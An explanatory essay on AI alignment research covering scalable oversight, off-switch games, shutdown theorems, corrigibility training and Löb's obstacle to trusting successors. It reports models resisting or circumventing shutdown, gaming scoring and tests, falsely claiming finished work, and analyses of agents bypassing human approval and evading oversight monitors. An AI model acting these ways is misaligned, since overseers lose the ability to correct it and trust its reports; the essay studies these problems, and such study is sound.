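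According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method transferred unevenly, scoring 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. One of the agents' top methods improved Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, by half a point, which could have been chance. The 0.97 also probably overstates how well the best method works, because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time. Some agents tried to game the scoring, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

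In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten faults, including deception and flattery, out of small models. The best methods closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score on the tests for deception, but only 26% on those for flattery. For all ten faults, training with the top method also raised scores above the untrained model's on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

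The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing results, whereas the agents could try well over a hundred methods for most faults. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts and excluded those attempts.

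None of these experiments tests a gap like the one between people and a superintelligence. Wen and colleagues' student was eight times the size of its teacher, but people already knew the right answers and used them to calculate the PGR. Nobody could calculate it for a superintelligence doing work that people can't judge, because nobody would know the ceiling. The students had also learned from text written by people who can do these tasks. A superintelligence might have to use knowledge that nobody has written down, and it isn't clear that a weak teacher's labels could bring that out. The results are good evidence that AI agents can speed up research when success can be scored automatically, but both teams say that much of alignment research isn't like that.

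### Oversight success as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances of success change with the capability gap between it and the system it judges. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the Guard. They measured general capability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They also gave each model two ratings in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini.

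Their model assumes that a player's skill at a game, *E*, stays flat until its general rating, *g*, reaches some minimum *g*₁, then rises in a straight line,

*E* = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁),

and flattens again once the player has nothing left to learn. The slope α says how much an extra point of general capability is worth in that game. The usual Elo formula turns the difference between the Guard's skill and the Houdini's into the Guard's chance of success.

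They checked the shape on a simple game in which two players take turns counting to 21, adding between one and four each time. Whoever says 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then always says 6, 11, 16 and 21 can't lose, even to a superintelligence. An ideal oversight method would give the overseer the same guarantee, but none of the four more realistic games had one. The table shows the estimated success rates for a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general capability.

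| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers must identify a hidden killer by talking | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must choose the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate does much better than the others, but the estimate is that, at this gap, listening to the debate hardly improves on the 50% a judge would score by tossing a coin.

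These estimates are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines beyond that range and assumed that skill never levels off. If the difference in skill predicted by those lines is wrong by 100 points, a 10% chance of success in a single game becomes about 6% or 16%.

There is also reason to expect at least one line, the one for Backdoor Code, to bend. More capable Houdinis won more often there because more of their altered programs worked. Guards caught working programs from strong and weak Houdinis about equally often. Once nearly all of a Houdini's programs work, it can't improve further in that way. Real systems might then improve in other ways, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

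The general ratings come from votes, so they measure what voters like, and the gap between a superintelligence and people may have no meaning on this scale. The players were also existing models, all from early 2025 or before, following instructions to play a role. The experiments are better evidence that the type of oversight matters than that any particular percentage is right.

### Chains of overseers

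The estimates in the table already assume the best number of intermediate overseers. In a chain, people or a trusted model check a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. If skill rises one point for every point of general capability on both sides, the chance that every check succeeds is

P = [1 / (1 + 10^((*g*/*n* − *a*)/400))]^*n*,

where *g* is now the total gap, *n* is the number of checks, and *a* is the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal capability.

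Suppose the gap is 1,200 points and the rules of the game give the Guard an advantage of 800. A single check succeeds 9% of the time, a chain of three 75%, and a chain of seven, the best length, 83%. Smaller steps make each check much more likely to succeed, which more than makes up for needing more checks. But a chain can only multiply an advantage the overseer already has, not create one. If the Guard has no advantage between equals, one check succeeds 0.1% of the time and a chain of three 0.08%.

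Even an 83% chance of success is poor for something people may have to repeat. If developers needed a new chain for every generation of AI and any failure were permanent, the chance of keeping control would fall below half after four generations.

The formula also treats each check as independent and each approved model as fully trustworthy. Bowkis and colleagues dispute both assumptions for the most ambitious chain, in which each generation of AI research agents helps show that the next is safe. They argue that honest mistakes are enough to break the chain, even without deliberate sabotage. After training on human approval, the errors that remain are the ones people don't notice. The agents may also make mistakes unlike any human's, or use arguments that no human can follow.

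Shared errors are the worst problem. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that they all rest on a false assumption that makes them miss it, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. Agents that share training data and parameters are likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate has no good way to combine evidence whose errors may be shared, because it examines one line of argument at a time.

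They also cite developers' own figures on how models behave when they can't complete a task. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can easily catch this behaviour when they already know the task is impossible.

### What economists assume about the agent

Employers, patients and shareholders often rely on people who know more than they do. Economists study this as the principal–agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent whose interests differ from hers and whose actions she can't fully observe.

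For example, a shop owner hires a courier. Careful driving takes £20 worth of effort and delivers the goods intact 90% of the time, while careless driving takes no effort and delivers them intact 50% of the time. If the owner could watch him, she could pay him £20 on condition that he drove carefully. Since she can't, she pays a bonus for each intact delivery. The bonus must be at least £50 for raising his chance of earning it by 40 percentage points to be worth £20 of effort. With a £50 bonus, a careful courier earns £45 on average. The £25 left after subtracting his effort is called an agency rent, which the owner pays because she can't watch him.

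In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that Paul Christiano's scenario, in which automated systems gain influence until people can no longer recover control, doesn't fit what economists know about agency failures. *And the AI would have got away with it too* replies that agents do betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument assumes that institutions or rivals will keep AI systems in check.

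Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, conclude that the economic findings don't transfer easily to AI, either as evidence for the risk or against it. The models rarely include an agent who is more intelligent than the principal, and small changes in their assumptions can change the results. Agency rents, which measure how much an agent is overpaid, are also too narrow a measure, because losing control of an AI system could do far more harm than overpaying it.

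The shop owner's calculation assumes that she knows everything the courier could do and how likely each option is to succeed, even though she can't see what he does. Suppose he can also replace broken goods with cheap copies, which she has never thought of. This costs him £5 and fools the customer 95% of the time, so he makes £42.50 from it, compared with £25 from driving carefully. The bonus meant to encourage careful driving now rewards fraud. She also can't prepare a response to an action she doesn't know about, so she lacks the variety that Ashby's law requires.

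*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists' tools for designing incentives already cover much of what AI researchers call scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals. Those tools may help with current systems, whose options people can mostly list. For a superintelligence, the more relevant work may be on incomplete contracts, which don't say what each side should do in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be. When a case comes up that a human contract doesn't mention, courts and shared customs help settle what the parties should do. Instructions to a superintelligence would leave out far more cases, including some that only the superintelligence had thought of.

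## Systems built to accept correction

An employer who can't list everything an employee might do, or check most of what the employee does, has to rely partly on the employee's character. The people who run a superintelligence may be in the same position, and some of their control would then have to come from the system's own dispositions.

Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down and doesn't work against them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists four requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The system should tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes.

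For some systems these dispositions don't matter. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays games. It doesn't know that people can switch it off and couldn't stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. If a system can disable its off switch, copy itself to another server or make threats, whether it shuts down also depends on its own goals. Like Russell's coffee robot, it can achieve most goals better by staying on.

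### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a goal that would give a system a reason not to disable its off switch. In their game, a robot considering an action can take it immediately, bypassing the person in charge. It can also switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what that is.

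Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth 10 to her and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2, on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for her decision and she never makes a mistake, she will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, on average. A robot that disabled the switch could expect at most 2, which is worse by its own standard.

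Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The result depends on the robot treating her decision as information about what she wants. If it instead treated the switch as a random event that would stop the action half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would act at once.

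### When the system is surer than the person

Suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *p*) × 10 − 0.4 × *p* × 10 = 6 − 10*p*,

which is more than 2 only if *p* is below 0.4.

That threshold is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. More generally, if the robot believes the action is good with probability *q*, acting is worth 10(2*q* − 1) and waiting is worth 10(*q* − *p*). A robot that leans towards acting should therefore wait only if *p* is less than 1 − *q*.

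| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect human | Waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

A large capability gap weakens the case for waiting because the system becomes more certain and the person becomes more likely to misjudge the complicated actions it proposes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say the car shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

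They assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes that assumption and works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

Designers could try to keep the robot permanently unsure of itself, but this makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from, as a superintelligence would.

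They also point out that the result can fail if the robot has other ways to learn what the person wants. Suppose it could disable the switch, study records of her past choices, and then decide with a 1% chance of error. This would be worth 6 − 0.1, or 5.9, compared with 5.5 for waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time. AI-safety writers call this the problem of fully updated deference. A system that defers only to learn what people want has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can.

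If the robot is right about what she wants, she benefits when it ignores her mistakes. But it may be wrong in a way that more evidence won't correct. Suppose its designers allowed for only two possibilities, that she wants her house as tidy as possible or as quiet as possible. In fact she wants to find her papers where she left them. As the robot watches her, it may become certain of one of these wrong answers, and if she then reaches for the switch, it will treat that as a mistake.

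### When each side sees only part of the situation

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave each side information that the other lacks. In one example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant's code works properly on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth to both of them.

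| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks permission, the person's best policy is to allow the code when her computer has version 2.0 and refuse it when it has version 1.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4, or 1, on average. The two do better if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0. She then knows that any request is about code for 2.0, so she can refuse exactly when the code would crash her computer. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75.

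So even an assistant that shares a perfectly rational person's goals may do best to bypass her. Remedies that seem obvious, such as giving her more information or letting the assistant tell her more, can make this happen more often. In a variant with three operating systems, showing the person the full version number instead of just its first digit makes it best for the assistant to stop asking about one of two types of code. In other examples, adding one message to those the assistant can send makes it go from always waiting for her to almost never doing so.

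If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her. A superintelligence could rarely share all its observations in the time a person has. If it also knows everything she knows, it loses nothing by never asking her.

The assistant and the person have the same payoffs in these games, so whenever the assistant bypasses her, it does so for her benefit. But someone who sees a real system skip an approval can't tell from this whether it shares her goals. Garber and colleagues also assume that the two interact only once and that asking doesn't reduce their payoff. Both off-switch papers analyse mathematical models, so neither shows that developers can train a system to have the required goal.

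### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley considers agents whose goals may be quite different from what people want. He looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In his basic setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose these choices lead to a 50%, 10% and 90% chance of shutdown, respectively. If the agent values staying on at 10 and shutdown at 4, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7, trying to prevent a press 9.4, and trying to get the button pressed 4.6, so it tries to prevent a press. If its designers instead reward shutdown so that it is worth 12, the agent will try to get the button pressed.

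Thornley's First Theorem extends this to many agents that don't maximise expected utility. It assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that the agent plans by reasoning backwards from later choices. It also assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, except for the consequences. Such an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers the outcome in which it stays on, and to cause shutdown if it prefers the other outcome.

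The Second Theorem suggests that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. According to the Third Theorem, patient agents will accept losses now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and more patient agents will accept larger losses. This is a problem for developers because agents need patience to carry out long projects.

Thorstad replies that the First Theorem leaves out the effect of asking an agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent asked to shut down may infer that carrying on would be dangerous. An agent that respects human preferences may also care whether it obeyed, which violates the theorem's assumption about interfering with the button. Thorstad adds that an agent that falls well short of doing everything people want need not be willing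 to cause a catastrophe after someone has emphatically told it to stop.

So the theorem doesn't establish that advanced agents will resist shutdown requests. But an agent that complies because it infers that something is wrong has the same reason to wait as the agent in the off-switch game, and that reason weakens as the capability gap grows. An agent that valued obedience for its own sake wouldn't have that weakness, but developers would have to train it to do so, and Thornley argues that training an agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button would be difficult.

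Experiments show that current systems sometimes get around a shutdown but usually respond to clear instructions. As Thorstad recounts, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, o3 still got around it in 2% of runs, GPT-5 in none and Grok 4 in 72%. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%. Google DeepMind researchers eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply. The models had a task to finish and no reason to think that continuing would do harm, so these results are weak evidence of how a system with a dangerous goal of its own would behave.

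### Agents with no preference about when they stop

In the button example, the agent leaves the button alone only if it values staying on and shutting down exactly equally. Even a slight improvement to either option creates a preference. A preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, can remain after such improvements.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) uses gaps of this kind. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers earning £5 in a one-hour shift to earning £3 in the same time, but has no preference between £5 in one hour and £50 in ten. He proves that, given some further conditions, the agent will never give up anything it values to change how long it is likely to run.

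Suppose an agent has an even chance of shutting down early, with two coins, or late, with ten. By spending one coin, it can reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 10%. This would raise its expected total from 6 to 8.2 coins, so an agent that maximises coins would spend it. Thornley's agent wouldn't, because it would have one coin fewer whether it shut down early or late.

*Towards shutdownable agents* reports tests of a reward designed to produce these preferences. An agent faces the same situation 32 times. Its reward for a given length shrinks each time it chooses that length again, so it learns to vary the length while doing as well as possible within each. Researchers tried this on simple agents that collect coins on a grid, then on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also gave the language models 500 questions, unlike those used in training, that let a model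 give something up to delay its shutdown.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: average probability of paying to delay | 62% | 30% |
| Qwen: questions where paying is its likeliest answer | 59% | 1% |
| Llama: average probability of paying to delay | 42% | 23% |
| Llama: questions where paying is its likeliest answer | 53% | 0% |

The training clearly carried over to new questions, but imperfectly. The models still accepted a worse result to delay shutdown with an average probability of 23% to 30%. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so would have improved its result however long it ran. In an earlier test that offered a smaller Llama model ways to influence a human overseer, the training reduced its rate of choosing them from 91% to 47%. All these models answered multiple-choice questions about a hypothetical shutdown and had no way to prevent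 a real one.

Thorstad objects that such agents would be much less useful. On the grids, an agent can press a button to get more time, but one with Thornley's preferences presses it in only about half of its runs, however many more coins it could collect with the extra time. The researchers measured usefulness as the share of coins an agent collected out of those available in the time it had chosen, so their scores don't reflect this loss. Taken literally, the proposal would also produce a cleaning robot that won't go out of its way to recharge. That may be acceptable if people are willing to recharge it, but it gives developers a commercial reason to prefer agents that keep themselves running.

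### Ranking obedience above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) weights deference to humans above the system's task. He scores the system separately on five things, from most to least heavily weighted: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

Suppose the task can be worth anything from −10 to 10, and the system scores 100 for waiting for approval and −100 for acting without it. By skipping approval, the system would lose 200 points and could gain at most 20 on the task. It would wait even if it were 99% sure of its action and the person erred 5% of the time, so this design avoids the problem of fully updated deference. Nayebi proves that a system that maximises the total will always wait for approval in a single round if the gaps between the weights are large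 enough.

The proof assumes that developers can measure all five scores accurately and that the system maximises them. Deferring to people also doesn't ensure good results. To show that people benefit on average, Nayebi must assume that the overseer stops the system whenever her information implies that continuing would be worse than stopping. The overseer may not know enough about a superintelligence's plans to do that reliably.

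His result for many rounds covers systems that learn the scores imperfectly, but its conditions are very restrictive. The loss from one violation must exceed anything the system might gain in later rounds. For the fourth score, that loss is less than its weight, *w*. The three higher scores all have weights above *w*, so the later rounds could be worth more than 8*w* × γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. The condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The system would then value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one, so it would be very bad at long projects.

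Even then, Nayebi's bound on the probability of a violation soon becomes too loose to be useful. With γ at 0.1, it multiplies the learning errors by about 1.1 billion over ten rounds. A real system might do far better than the bound, but Nayebi reports no experiments.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer meant to keep a utility maximiser from resisting changes to its goals. Holtman proved that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" simulated worlds and illustrated it with simulated agents. In a hostile world, something might be strong enough to break the layer.

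*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. With non-Archimedean utilities, some things matter so much that no amount of anything else can outweigh them, which violates the continuity axiom. The person sends the system both her preferences and an instruction about shutting down, and the theory requires the two to be independent.

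### Approving a successor

A corrigible system could help build a more capable one that isn't corrigible, just as people who accept correction from their parents may raise children who don't. In a comment on *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of Thornley's proposal conceded that the proposed preferences alone don't guarantee that an agent will create only agents that share them. The commenter hoped that agents would mostly copy themselves, since exact copies are easy to make and keep the same preferences. Nayebi requires every new agent to inherit the five scores unchanged.

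But an exact copy is no more capable than the original. A designer can't predict every action of a more capable successor, just as Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its every move. Arbital calls this Vinge's principle. It applies to people building an AI system, an AI system building another, and a system rewriting its own code. The designer has to approve the successor without knowing what actions it will take, based on a general claim such as that they will all be safe.

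*Embedded Agency* says the designer should trust the successor to apply its intelligence to the designer's goals, even though the designer can't predict exactly what it will do. People do this informally when they plan a trip roughly and trust themselves to work out the details on the way.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A designer might hope to prove the general claim mathematically. Suppose an AI system acts only if it can prove, using a fixed set of rules, that an action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same policy with the same rules. The successor will take an action *x* only if the rules prove that *x* is safe. To conclude that *x* really will be safe, the first system has to prove this statement for every *x*:

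"If the rules prove that *x* is safe, then *x* is safe."

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. As stated in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), it applies to any rules at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. If such rules prove "if the rules prove X, then X", they also prove X.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If the rules prove L, then X." Suppose the rules prove "if the rules prove X, then X".

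1. If the rules prove L, they can also confirm that they have proved it. Together, L and that confirmation give X, so the rules prove X.
2. The rules can carry out that reasoning themselves, so they prove "if the rules prove L, then the rules prove X".
3. Combining this with the starting assumption, the rules prove "if the rules prove L, then X".
4. That sentence is L. The rules have therefore proved L, and by step 1 they prove X.

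The first system can therefore prove that it should trust the successor about *x* only if it can already prove that *x* is safe. It would have to check every action in advance, which it can't do, according to Vinge's principle. If it proved that it should trust the successor about every action, it could also prove that every harmful action was safe, so its proofs would be worthless.

The problem arises even when the successor is an exact copy, so it doesn't come from the successor being more intelligent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a machine in this position can't confirm that its own reasoning is sound, even before it changes anything. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in several standard logics of knowledge and belief when they allow self-referential sentences.

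### Partial solutions

One way around the obstacle is to give the successor weaker rules, because a strong set of rules can often prove that a weaker set is sound. But if every generation does this, each can prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes two constructions in which each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. Another option is to forbid the machine from rewriting certain parts of its code.

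*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* offers two logics that avoid the obstacle. Other researchers replace proof with probability, so that a system can trust its successor's reasoning without being certain of it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a partial workaround, and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. According to *Embedded Agency*, the results so far cover only limited ways of making decisions, such as accepting any option above a threshold.

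Developers today release language models without proving them safe, so Löb's theorem won't prevent anyone from building a successor. The theorem does rule out one kind of certainty, even for an ideal reasoner. Developers have to rely on tests and other evidence, which leave some chance of error in each generation.

That matters more as AI systems do more of the work. The agents that Wen and colleagues used already found training methods that beat those of human researchers on one measure. A more capable model usually comes from a new training run, and nobody knows how to copy a disposition such as corrigibility directly from one trained network into a different one. As with chains of overseers, even a small chance of failure in each generation adds up over many generations.

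Corrigible systems would give people a chance to stop after any generation and correct mistakes. But once a generation is no longer corrigible, it may resist correction, and it may also help design the next one.
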